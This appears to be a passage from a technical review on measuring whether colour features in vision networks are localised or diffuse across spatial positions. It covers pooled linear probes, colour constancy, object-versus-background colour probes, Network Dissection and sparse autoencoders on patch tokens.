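$$w \cdot \bar h + b = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h(p)\right) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \bigl(w \cdot h(p) + b\bigr).$$

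The weights can move inside the sum because the probe is linear, and so can the constant $b$, because the average of $N$ copies of $b$ is $b$. So the score for the image is exactly the average of the scores the same probe gives at each position.

If $w$ gives weight 1 to the feature from the earlier example and 0 to all others, and $b = -0.3$, the pooled score is 0.21 in both cases. When the same probe is applied at each position, the localised feature scores 4.7 on the object and −0.3 elsewhere, while the diffuse feature scores 0.21 everywhere. A probe trained on pooled vectors therefore gives a map of scores for every image, without needing labels for where the colour is.

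Zhou and colleagues used this identity, without the constant, to draw class activation maps, which show where in a classifier's last layer the evidence for a chosen class lies. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied it to all classes at once. The identity is exact only for the raw score of a linear probe on mean-pooled activations, before that score is converted to a probability. A probe with a hidden layer, or one trained on the class token, can still be run at each patch, but the patch scores no longer average to the image's score.

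Two networks with nearly the same pooled accuracy can have their evidence in very different places. Karjauv found this for object classes by training linear classifiers on image-level vectors from frozen networks, themselves trained without labels, and then running the classifiers at each position. Accuracy on whole images was 44.2% with DINOv1's ViT-B/16 and 47.7% with DINOv3's. At positions on the objects themselves, it was 16.1% with DINOv1 and 77.9% with DINOv3.

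Karjauv also ran five standard ImageNet classifiers position by position. In the two transformers, the object's class ranked first in at least one background cell in 89.2% and 90.3% of images. After Karjauv blacked out the object, these figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, which means that much of the background response had come from the object. The three convolutional networks had lower figures, 34.5% to 55.3%, which fell to between 24.6% and 34.7%. All these figures are rough, because a single cell is enough to count and a black rectangle is itself an unusual input, but they suggest that object information spreads further over the grid in transformers than in convolutional networks.

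Averaging can also hide a local signal. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, EfficientNet classified 3.8% of the images correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one grid cell for 30.6%. Some of those matches will be chance, because the classifier can be right in any of many cells. Even so, a failed colour probe on mean-pooled activations is weak evidence that the colour is absent.

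### Position that survives in the channels

Pooling removes the spatial grid, but the pooled vector can still encode where things were. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* by pasting a small photograph into one cell of a black canvas and training a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and the network's answer was the channel with the highest spatial mean, with no layers after the pooling.

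The network identified the correct cell with 100% accuracy on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 cells. In a second network, the researchers randomly shuffled the order of the channels between the pooling and a final linear layer. Accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%, still well above the chance levels of 11%, 4% and 2%. The shuffle had a much smaller effect on naming the object in the photograph, reducing accuracy from about 82% to between 70% and 74%. Identifying position therefore depended heavily on which channel was active, much more than identifying the object did.

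Shuffling the positions in a channel's map doesn't change its mean, but pooled values can still reveal where an object is, because moving the object in the image makes the network compute a new map. Convolutional layers can detect the border of the image, so one channel may come to respond to red in the left half and another to red in the right half. A red mug on the left might then give pooled values of 0.51 and 0, and a red mug on the right 0 and 0.51. Both channels are localised, and their pooled values still show which side the mug is on.

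Training a network to report locations shows only that such a code is possible. Islam and colleagues also trained a small readout on frozen ResNet-18 models, built for ordinary classification and segmentation, and recovered location from them. To test whether a network uses the code, they took a model that labels every pixel of street scenes and ranked its 2,048 pooled channels by how much each changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the model's overlap score from 74.0% to 64.7%, whereas zeroing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%.

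Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, found that many layers learn smooth filters that average neighbouring values, so the network does some pooling well before the final step. Their measurements concern small shifts and distortions, so coarse position, such as left or right, may survive. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling made VGG-based networks far less sensitive to shifts, but accuracy still dipped periodically, recovering when the shift was a multiple of the width of the network's internal pooling windows.

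In a colour test, the pooled response to a red mug may therefore change when the mug moves, even if the feature is equally selective for red everywhere it responds. Averaging over many placements of the mug keeps these changes from being mistaken for differences in colour. Using a probe to decode "red on the left" from a pooled vector does not show that the left-hand positions of the grid were active.

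### Where one answer for the whole image is right

Estimating the colour of the light calls for pooling. If one lamp lights the whole scene, the correct output is a single colour, and every surface provides evidence about it. Researchers score an estimate by treating its red, green and blue values as a vector and measuring the angle between that vector and the true light's.

Two old methods apply the mean and the maximum directly to pixels. The grey-world method assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so any tint in the mean comes from the light. The white-patch method assumes that the brightest response comes from a surface that reflects all the light falling on it. Bianco, Cusano and Schettini (2015), in *Single and Multiple Illuminant Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe both as cases of one formula, which for each colour channel amounts to the generalised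 mean, with $\gamma = 1$ for grey-world and $\gamma = \infty$ for white-patch. The grey-world method fails when a red wall fills the picture, and the white-patch method can fail because of a single coloured highlight.

*FC4* (Hu, Wang and Lin, 2017) reports an average error of 6.36° for grey-world and 7.55° for white-patch on a standard set of 568 photographs. Shades-of-Grey, which uses an exponent between those of the other two methods, had an error of 4.93°. *Colour Constancy* (2017) also compromises between grey-world and white-patch, by averaging only the top few per cent of values and using local contrast to set the percentage.

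Hu and colleagues let a network learn how much each region should count. For each region $i$, it produces an estimate of the light, $\hat g_i$, scaled to length one, and a confidence $c_i$. The pooled answer is

$$g = \sum_i c_i\,\hat g_i, \qquad \hat g = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

For example, a photograph taken in white light might show a banana in one of its four regions and a blank yellowish wall in the other three. The banana region gives the correct estimate of the light's colour, (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), because bananas have a known colour. The wall regions give (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), because a white wall in yellow light would look the same. Pooling the four estimates with equal weights gives a light with 61% as much blue as red. Weighting them by confidence, with 0.9 for the banana region and 0.1 for each wall region, raises this to 86%, closer to the true 100%.

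The network needs no labels for confidence. If a region's estimate moves the pooled answer towards the true light, training raises that region's confidence; otherwise the confidence falls. Confidence also scales the error signal that reaches each local estimate, so the network learns little from ambiguous regions. After training, faces, rich textures, bright patches and reflections had high confidence, and plain-coloured areas had low confidence. In the SqueezeNet version, weighted pooling reduced the average error from 1.81° to 1.65°, and the error on the hardest quarter of images from 4.13° to 3.78°.

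*Cascading Convolutional Color Constancy* (2019) later replaced the weighted pooling with a plain sum. A plain sum can still weight some regions more than others, because longer vectors contribute more to it. Hu and colleagues had found similar accuracy when they used the length of each region's vector as its confidence.

A colour feature that represents the pooled estimate at every position would be diffuse, even if most of its evidence came from a face and a shiny spoon. But a network needs more than the pooled estimate to judge a surface's colour. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) found that networks became worse at naming surface colours under changing light as cues from the surrounding scene were removed. In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and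 Gegenfurtner (2026) separated local from global cues in virtual scenes. In one condition, they placed the object on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed fixed whatever the light. In others, they shifted the average colour of the scene. Both people and the network did worse in either case, so the immediate surroundings matter too.

When a scene has two lights of different colours, a single estimate of the light's colour is wrong for part of the image. Bianco and colleagues estimate the light patch by patch and look for clusters among the estimates. If the main clusters are more than 3° apart, their method keeps the local estimates; otherwise it merges them into one. *Multi-illuminant Color Constancy via Multi-scale Illuminant Estimation and Fusion* (2025) combines several maps of the light, weighting them separately at each pixel.

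## Probing for the colour of the object and of the background

A photograph of a red mug on a grey table has an object colour and a background colour, and a vector that summarises the whole image may preserve one better than the other. Training a separate probe for each colour measures the difference. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, used this comparison to argue that one family of vision transformers represents surface colour globally. Their result is the closest published evidence on the object and background colours of photographs, but it has other possible explanations.

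### Two probes on one image vector

Both probes are linear and receive the same vector for each photograph. One learns to predict the object's colour and the other the background's.

People have to provide the colour labels. For *MegaCOIN* (2024), annotators used each image's class label to find the main object, chose its dominant colour from eleven basic English colour terms, and then chose the major colour behind it. The dataset in *ColorSense* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) labels 50,000 ImageNet photographs using seven colours and a category for everything else. If an object has two or three prominent colours, its label is the one that covers the most area. A single label can therefore leave out much of an object's surface, which limits how accurate any probe can be.

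Some colours are far more common than others in backgrounds, so plain accuracy would reward a probe for guessing the common ones. Balanced accuracy gives each of the $C$ colours equal weight:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct predictions for colour } c}{\text{images with colour } c}.$$

Suppose 60 test images have green backgrounds, 30 white and 10 red, and the probe is right on 54, 18 and 1 of them. Its plain accuracy is 73%, but its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. If the object probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the gap is

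$$\Delta = \text{BA}_{\text{object}} - \text{BA}_{\text{background}} = 0.65 - 0.53 = +0.12.$$

Igali and Shamoi call this gap object selectivity. It is positive when the object's colour is easier to read from the vector than the background's.

### Results for eleven encoders

Igali and Shamoi tested eleven vision transformers on the part of *MegaCOIN* that comes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The object probe used 7,997 images, balanced across the eleven colours. They calculated the gap from the 7,744 of these that also had a valid background label.

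| Training | Models | Image vector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images with text | CLIP (two sizes), OpenCLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 | Projected image embedding | +0.12 to +0.14 |
| Class labels, or self-distillation (matching the output of a slowly updated copy of the network) | Two ImageNet ViTs; two DINOv2 models | Class token for the ViTs; not specified for DINOv2 | +0.07 to +0.11 |
| Reconstructing hidden patches | Two masked autoencoders | Mean of the patch tokens | +0.02 and 0.00 |

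The models trained with text had the highest accuracy for the object's colour, and the masked autoencoders had the highest for the background's. The smaller masked autoencoder's confidence interval included zero, and neither masked autoencoder's interval overlapped that of any other model. The larger DINOv2 model had the lowest background accuracy even though it gives 1,024 numbers per image, as the larger masked autoencoder does, so the length of the vector does not explain the pattern.

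Igali and Shamoi conclude that masked autoencoders keep a more global representation of surface colour, while training with text ties colour more closely to the object. They suggest that training a network to rebuild pixels encourages it to retain colour everywhere. They warn that the models also differ in training data, size, patch size and recipe, so they report an association with the type of training, not a causal effect.

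### Pooling as another explanation

The three groups also differ in how the image vector was made, which could produce part of the gap, though this is an inference from the paper's methods and not one of its findings. Igali and Shamoi do not include the type of pooling in their list of differences between the models or among the study's limitations. They do mention as a limitation that the study used whole-image embeddings without object masks.

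Differences in pooling alone could change the gap between the two probes. Suppose every network had the same patch tokens, with the object's colour only in the tokens on the object and the background's colour only in those on the background. If the image vector is a weighted average of the patch tokens and the object's tokens have total weight $\alpha$, the object's colour enters the vector with strength $\alpha$ and the background's with strength $1-\alpha$. For a plain mean, $\alpha$ is the share of the image that the object covers, so an object filling half the image gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the two probes should do about equally well. A class token that puts 70% of its weight on the object gives 0.7 and 0.3, which favours the object probe.

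Real class tokens may not favour the object so clearly. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that in a supervised ViT-B/16, the patches scoring highest against the class token were mostly background.

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) test this more directly by keeping each encoder frozen and changing only how they turn its patch tokens into a vector. In one task, the probe had to identify a small target, which was a circle or a triangle in red, yellow or purple. When the target appeared alone on white, a linear probe on SigLIP scored 100.0% with the model's own summary vector and 99.8% with the mean of the patch tokens. On CLIP it scored 99.4% with the summary vector but only 52.8% with the mean. A probe that always got the colour right and guessed between the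 two shapes would score 50%, so the mean may have lost only the shape.

As a control, the same pooling should be used for every model, preferably mean pooling, because masked autoencoders have weak class tokens. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) describes these tokens as much poorer image summaries than the class tokens of networks trained to match embeddings. *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) found that most masked autoencoders' class tokens did no better than chance in its classification test, possibly because the training loss does not involve the class token.

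The researcher would average the last layer's patch tokens in all eleven models, retrain both probes on the same images, and compare the new gaps with the old ones. If CLIP's gap fell from about +0.12 to near zero, pooling would explain most of its difference from the masked autoencoders. If it hardly changed, the explanation based on training would be much stronger. Igali and Shamoi mean-pooled every model when they compared layers, and the masked autoencoders matched human colour categories best at nearly every depth. But that analysis used pictures of single colour chips, which have no separate object and background colours.

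### Colour that comes from knowing the object

A probe can also predict an object's colour without information about the colour of its pixels. If the vector identifies a banana, the probe can guess "yellow". Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva measured this effect in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026). They used up to five photographs of each of 708 kinds of object, and each kind had one of ten colours as its usual colour. They converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out their brightness, then trained linear probes to predict the usual colour from mean-pooled patch tokens.

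Accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 40.2% to 43.8% across five encoders, compared with 13.98% for always answering "white", the most common label. Accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher with the original colour photographs, so much of the signal still came from visible colour.

To check that the grey images held no trace of the original colours, Chen and colleagues also converted photographs of unnaturally recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. A probe for the unnatural colour stayed close to its baseline, but a probe for the usual colour did well. They also trained a probe to identify the object. In the later layers of four encoders, the predicted colour matched the usual colour of the predicted object in about 55–65% of cases. The figure was lower for the masked autoencoder.

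These results complicate the comparison of object and background colours. An object's identity can suggest its colour, so the object probe has an advantage on networks that identify objects well. Chen and colleagues found that the masked autoencoder identified objects less well than the other encoders, which might explain part of its small gap. But a vector that identifies a beach or a lawn also suggests a background colour, so the net effect on the gap is hard to predict.

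Chen and colleagues tested their probes on kinds of object that did not appear in training, but the probes could still use features shared by similar objects to predict colour. A better control is to show each kind of object equally often in every colour, so that its identity does not predict its colour. Where that is impossible, training the same probes on grey copies of the images shows how accurately they can predict the original colours without visible colour.

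The study also gives a hint about the effect of pooling, because it pooled all five encoders' features the same way. Adding the reported drops back to the grey scores gives accuracies on colour photographs of about 76% for both CLIP and the masked autoencoder, and 82% for SigLIP. The masked autoencoder therefore roughly matched CLIP on object colour. The comparison is loose because it uses each model's best layer, and without background labels we can't compute the gap between object and background accuracy.

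### What a gap of zero leaves open

Even if the masked autoencoders' small gap remained after these controls, it would not show that any single feature is diffuse. Suppose the red mug stands on a green cloth and covers 4 of 25 positions. One feature is 1 wherever there is red, another is 1 wherever there is green, and both are 0 elsewhere. Their means over all positions are 0.16 and 0.84. Both colours can be read from the pooled vector, which is global, even though both features are perfectly localised.

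The two means also don't show which colour belongs to the mug, so a probe has to rely on something else, such as the larger area usually being background. Michalkiewicz and colleagues showed that this can fail badly when 10 to 50 other shapes surround the target. They swapped colours or shapes between the target and another object, which left the total number of each colour and shape unchanged, and measured how often a probe was right both before and after the swap. For SigLIP, a small nonlinear probe was right both times in 3.5% of cases with mean pooling, close to the 2.8% expected by chance, and in 99.3% with only the target's own tokens. The target's tokens therefore contained its colour and shape, but the probe could rarely recover from the average which colour went with which shape.

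If the object and background have the same colour, a probe that detects only the picture's overall colour labels both correctly. Chiu and colleagues put such images in a separate group. Igali and Shamoi do not report excluding them, so it would be useful to recompute the gap using only images whose two labels differ.

A direction that a probe finds may also matter little to the network. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested colour directions by using them to change three models' outputs. At every image token, they removed the component along one colour's direction and added the same amount along another's, so that the output might describe a red rose as blue. Directions found by averaging the activations for each colour consistently worked better than those found by training probes.

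### Reading the object's colour from background tokens

A more precise test keeps the patch tokens separate. The researcher can use an outline of the object to sort the tokens into object and background groups, then train one probe for the object's colour and another for the background's colour on each group.

| Tokens given to the probe | Predicting the object's colour | Predicting the background's colour |
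|---|---|---|
| Object tokens only | Should succeed if the colour is present where the object is | Success suggests that background colour has reached the object |
| Background tokens only | Success suggests that object colour has spread | Should succeed if the colour is present where the background is |

The most important result is how well a probe predicts the object's colour from background tokens. If object colour is localised, the probe should do no better than a prediction from the background's pixels alone. If it is diffuse, the probe should work almost anywhere in the background. If the probe works on only a few background tokens, that would suggest the signal is displaced.

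In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) carried out one quarter of this design on two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each layer, they converted every image token into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. The local score for a colour is the fraction of competing colour words that rank below it. If "yellow" ranks above seven of nine competitors, its score at that position is 7/9. A classifier then combined the scores from all layers.

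Using only tokens inside the object's bounding box, the method separated correct from incorrect colours with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for LLaVA and 0.94 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The colour was therefore readable at the object. Veikherman and colleagues used the tokens outside the box to test for the object's presence but not its colour, so it is unknown whether the colour was also readable there. Computing the same colour score for those tokens would test this.

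Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, trained a separate probe at every token position of models of this type. Their test images had between 1 and 200 coloured shapes on a white background. They conclude that each token represents all the objects in the image to some extent, which would suggest that information is spread widely across tokens. But some of their images repeat one shape in one colour many times. In those images, a probe can read the colour of all the copies from a token that covers any one of them, so probes can succeed at many positions even if colour information has not spread. Using a single coloured object on a plain background avoids this problem.

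Even then, several things can make a background-token probe succeed for the wrong reason:

- **Object pixels in a background patch.** A patch at the object's edge can contain some of its colour. Dropping every patch that touches the outline, and preferably the next ring of patches too, reduces this risk.
- **Position in the image.** Objects tend to be near the centre, so background tokens close to an object also tend to be central. Near and distant tokens should be compared at the same image positions.
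- **Backgrounds that predict the object's colour.** A snowy scene makes a white animal more likely. A probe trained on the raw colours of the background patches gives a baseline for this.
- **Object identity.** A background token may carry information about what the object is, from which a probe can infer its usual colour. Giving the same objects randomly chosen colours removes this clue and the previous one.

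Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, show how much image position can matter. They encoded the same patches once in a full photograph and once in a crop, and measured how much each token changed. This tests dependence on context in general, not colour. In two DINOv2 models without register tokens, background tokens close to an object changed up to 36% more than distant ones. When they compared tokens at the same image positions, the difference almost disappeared. In the two models with registers, differences of 8% and 20% remained, mostly within 16 pixels of the object. Object pixels may explain some of this, because the patches are 14 pixels wide and those nearest the object can overlap it.

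### Sampling a few tokens at random

A related test measures how many tokens a probe needs. Yamada (2026) used it in *SiamJEPA* to measure how much information each patch token carries about an image's class, but did not test colour. The networks learned to predict the internal vectors of hidden patches. After training, Yamada ran complete images through each frozen network, averaged $k$ randomly chosen patch tokens out of 196, and gave the result to a probe already trained on the average of all 196. Yamada discarded the other tokens only after the last layer, so the chosen ones could already contain information from the whole image.

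| Training | Accuracy with 1 token | Accuracy with all 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Target patches shuffled, so location could not help | 54.2% | 71.1% |
| Targets in their normal order | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Normal order, with very little pressure for two partial views to agree | 1.8% | 68.2% |

Networks with similar accuracy on the full average can therefore differ greatly in accuracy on a single token. Single tokens in the network that scored 1.8% may have held more class information than that score implies. Yamada suggests that they had large position-specific components, which cancelled in the full average but overwhelmed a probe trained on such averages. Yamada therefore advises reading the scores as a ranking of the networks. Training a new probe for each value of $k$ would make the scores easier to interpret.

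For colour, the test needs a correction for tokens that happen to land on the object. If an object covers 20 of 196 positions, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is

$$P_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{176}{k}}{\binom{196}{k}}.$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ sampled tokens falls on the object is 10% for one token, 35% for four and 83% for sixteen. A strong localised signal would make accuracy rise with $k$ in about this way, whereas a strong diffuse signal would give high accuracy from the first token. Accuracy from a weak diffuse signal could also rise with $k$, because averaging reduces noise, so the shape of the curve alone cannot always distinguish a localised signal from a diffuse one. If the tokens are drawn only from the background and the object's colour is chosen at random, any improvement with $k$ must come from object colour that has reached the background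 tokens.

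## Measuring a colour feature position by position

A probe on the background tokens can show that an object's colour has reached them, but it uses every channel, so it does not show how any single feature behaves. A more direct test is to record one feature at every position and compare its map with where the colour is in the image. Two useful measures are how closely the active positions match the coloured ones and what fraction of the grid is active.

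### Recording the map and marking the colour

1. Choose images in which the colour covers only part of the picture, because a plain coloured field cannot separate a localised feature from a diffuse one.
2. Run each image and its grey copy through the network. Save the vectors $h(p)$ before any pooling, and drop the class and register tokens.
3. Compute $A_k(p)$ at every position and subtract the value from the grey copy.
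4. Work out which pixels each position stands for. Mark the position as coloured if more than a chosen share of those pixels, say half, have the colour.
5. Compare the map with the marked positions.

Aligning positions with the image is simple in a vision transformer, where each position is one square patch of the resized and cropped image. Any outline drawn on the original photograph must be resized and cropped the same way. In a convolutional network, a position corresponds to the centre of its receptive field, whose location depends on strides and padding. The researcher can shrink the colour mask to the grid or enlarge the activation map to the size of the image. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn that enlarged maps may be a few pixels out of place, because a unit's response is not always centred in its receptive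 field.

The subtraction removes activity tied to a fixed place in the frame, as well as any constant background response. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features in early transformer layers that tend to activate on particular rows, columns or patches. Such a feature can look concentrated without tracking any colour. The difference is negative where the colour suppresses a feature, so increases and decreases need separate maps.

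### Overlap with the coloured area

Let $M$ be the set of positions where the feature exceeds a cut-off, and $L$ the set of coloured positions. Their intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

Suppose a red mug covers 20 positions of a 14×14 grid and a feature is active at 20 positions, 12 of them on the mug. The union of the two sets contains 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 positions, so the overlap (intersection over union) is 12/28 = 0.43. If the 20 active positions were scattered at random, about two would land on the mug and the overlap would be about 0.05.

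The overlap score is the same whether the other eight active positions form a rim around the mug or lie on a distant part of the table, but only the rim is compatible with a localised feature. Widening the mask by one position in every direction and recomputing the score distinguishes the two cases.

The result also depends on the cut-off. In the example, the feature might equal 6 at twelve of the mug's positions, 2 at its other eight, 4 at eight positions just outside the mug, and 0.5 at the remaining 168.

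| Cut-off | Active positions | Of these, on the mug | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 196 | 20 | 0.10 |

The overlap falls, rises and falls again as the cut-off drops, so a researcher who picks the best cut-off after seeing the results will overstate the match. It is safer to choose the cut-off using other images or to report scores for several cut-offs. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) matches features to object parts without a cut-off, by correlating the activation map with a mask that is 1 on the part and 0 elsewhere. For the map above, this correlation is 0.77. The correlation is undefined for a perfectly even map, which has no variation, so it cannot replace a measure of spread.

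Large coloured areas inflate the overlap. A feature that is active everywhere has an overlap equal to the coloured fraction of the image, which is 0.10 for the mug but 0.92 for a close-up of a tomato that fills 23 of 25 positions.

### The effective fraction of active positions

The second measure needs no cut-off and no mask. For a feature with values of zero or more on $N$ positions, the effective fraction is

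$$E = \frac{\left(\sum_p A_k(p)\right)^2}{N \sum_p A_k(p)^2}.$$

If the feature has the same positive value at $n$ of the $N$ positions and is zero elsewhere, $E$ equals $n/N$. For example, a feature equal to 5 at 20 of 196 positions has $E$ = 100²/(196 × 500) ≈ 0.10, and one with the same positive value at every position has $E$ = 1. Doubling every value leaves $E$ unchanged, so $E$ measures the feature's spread independently of its strength.

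Weak activity over a large area strongly affects $E$. The map in the cut-off example has an effective fraction of 0.33, but replacing the 0.5 at the 168 background positions with zero lowers it to 0.12. If the weak background activity remains after subtracting the grey copy, the feature has both a strong localised response and a weak diffuse one, and the researcher should report both.

A single extreme value has the opposite effect. A feature equal to 0.5 at 195 positions and 50 at one has an effective fraction of 0.04, although it is active at every position. Some large transformers have a few patch tokens with extreme values, so it is worth computing $E$ again without the largest one or two values.

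The effective fraction $E$ must be compared with $f$, the fraction of the image that is coloured. A localised feature should give $E = 0.5$ on a picture that is half red, but the same value on a picture with a small red mug would mean that the activity had spread well beyond the mug. The ratio $E/f$ is close to 1 for an evenly active localised feature and equals $1/f$ for a fully diffuse one. The diffuse feature's ratio is 9.8 for the mug, which is easy to distinguish from 1, but only 1.09 for the tomato, which is too close to 1 to be a useful test. A series of images with coloured areas of different sizes is better than any single image, because a localised feature's $E$ should rise with $f$ while a diffuse feature's stays near 1.

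The two measures together separate the three activation maps drawn in the first section, where the mug covers 4 of 25 positions and so $f = 0.16$. With a cut-off of 3, they give:

| Map | IoU | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | 1 | 0.16 |
| Diffuse | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Displaced | 0 | 0.08 |

Grid size affects both measures. For example, a 224×224-pixel image might contain a red square 32 pixels wide, aligned with the grid, and a feature might be equally active on the square and at every adjacent position. The square covers 2% of the image at any grid size.

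| Grid | Coloured positions | Active positions | IoU | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 14×14 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 28×28 | 16 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

All three maps are localised under the definition used here, which allows for adjacent positions. But on the coarse grid, the feature's effective fraction is nine times the coloured fraction, so the feature could be mistaken for a partly diffuse one. Comparisons between layers or networks with different grids therefore need larger objects or a mask widened by one position.

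### Network Dissection and its treatment of colour

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the overlap test in *Network Dissection* to label the units of convolutional networks. They merged several datasets of outlined objects, parts, materials and textures into one collection with 1,197 concepts. Software gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, so colour needed no human outlines. Each colour therefore had far more examples than other concepts, with an average of 59,250 images compared with 491 for an object.

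For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a cut-off that the unit exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above the cut-off, and compared it with every concept's mask. The score sums over images $x$ before dividing:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and it received only the label with that score. A unit that responds to red buses might therefore count only as a "bus" unit, even though it also responds to colour.

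In AlexNet, colour and texture labels dominated the first two convolutional layers, while object and part labels became more common deeper in the network. In the extended version of their study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also examined a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. It had almost no colour units, as expected, since its input contains no colour. Human raters approved the automatic labels for colour units 44% of the time in AlexNet's first layer and 67% in the fifth, compared with 92% and 100% for labels written by people.

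*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 pass mark as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best example units overlap with their concepts by no more than about 30%. Bau and colleagues had reported that other pass marks change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That result supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a particular unit stands for a particular colour.

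For colour, the 0.5% cut-off may be the greater difficulty. If a colour covers a share $f$ of all pixels and a unit is active on 0.5% of them, the overlap can't be much higher than $0.005/f$, even if every active pixel has the right colour. This limit is 0.25 for a colour that covers 2% of the dataset, but for one that covers 20% it is 0.025, which is below the pass mark. A common colour could therefore have no detectors, even if a unit responded only to that colour.

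A looser cut-off raises the limit, but it also raises the overlap expected by chance. If a unit's activity is unrelated to a colour that covers 20% of pixels, the expected overlap is about 0.005 when 0.5% of positions count as active, and just over 0.04 when 5% do, which is enough to pass. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.25% to 4%, the looser settings gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. A unit for paintings and a unit for horses were both relabelled "brown". The researchers took this to mean that both were generally sensitive to brown, but chance overlap with a common colour might partly explain the new labels.

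In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each range. In untrained networks, where activations are random, the search kept returning the same few labels, often unions of colours such as "black or blue or grey". In a trained ResNet18, 93% of the weakest ranges also got such labels. The average overlap was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest, so a colour label with a high overlap can be nearly meaningless. An untrained copy of the network is a good control for any colour overlap.

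La Rosa and colleagues object to using only the strongest activations, which they say give a partial view of a unit. They found that weaker activations often cover the area around the object that stronger ones mark. For a colour feature, the active area would then spread outwards from the object as the activation cut-off falls.

A unit can respond to a concept even when its overlap with that concept is low. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a ResNet18 unit that had zero overlap with "ocean" even though ocean scenes were among the images that activated it most. This example concerns a scene, but a colour feature that activates away from the coloured pixels would produce the same result.

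A diffuse colour feature could pass Network Dissection easily. For example, a feature might give the average redness of the image at every position, in a dataset where red covers 3% of pixels. Its strongest 0.5% of activations would come from the reddest images. If these are 80% red, the overlap is 0.004/0.031 = 0.13, not far below the 0.17 of a perfectly localised feature. A "red" label from a score pooled over the whole dataset is therefore poor evidence that a unit is local. Computing the overlap separately for each image, on pictures with small red areas, would distinguish the two kinds of feature.

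### Sparse autoencoders on patch tokens

Network Dissection was designed for single units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so units are better candidates than random directions. Learned directions can be better still. In blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people found sparse-autoencoder latents more interpretable than units in every layer.

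To obtain a map for each latent, researchers train the SAE on individual patch tokens instead of on one vector per image. The SAE rebuilds each token as

$$\hat h(p) = b + \sum_k A_k(p)\, d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction that latent $k$ adds to the token. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\sum_p \left( \lVert h(p) - \hat h(p) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k A_k(p) \right),$$

in which $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity is penalised. The penalty pushes most latents to zero at most positions.

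Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built an SAE of this type, PatchSAE, for a CLIP vision transformer with a 14×14 grid. They trained it on the output of the eleventh of twelve layers and gave it 49,152 latents. They scored a latent for a whole image by counting the tokens where it exceeded a small cut-off. Dividing this count by $N$ gives a cruder measure than the effective fraction, because it counts every token above the cut-off equally, however active the latent is there. They displayed a latent by multiplying each image patch by the latent's activation there, so that inactive patches went dark.

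Some of the latents that Lim and colleagues display are for colour. When they compared two photographs of hens, a latent for "yellow" was active for only one, and the display highlighted the patches that contributed. Another example highlights yellow flowers. These pictures suggest that CLIP has localised colour features late in the network, but the team chose interpretable latents from the ten most active for each photograph and did not measure their overlap with a colour mask. The examples therefore can't show how common such latents are or whether other colour latents are diffuse.

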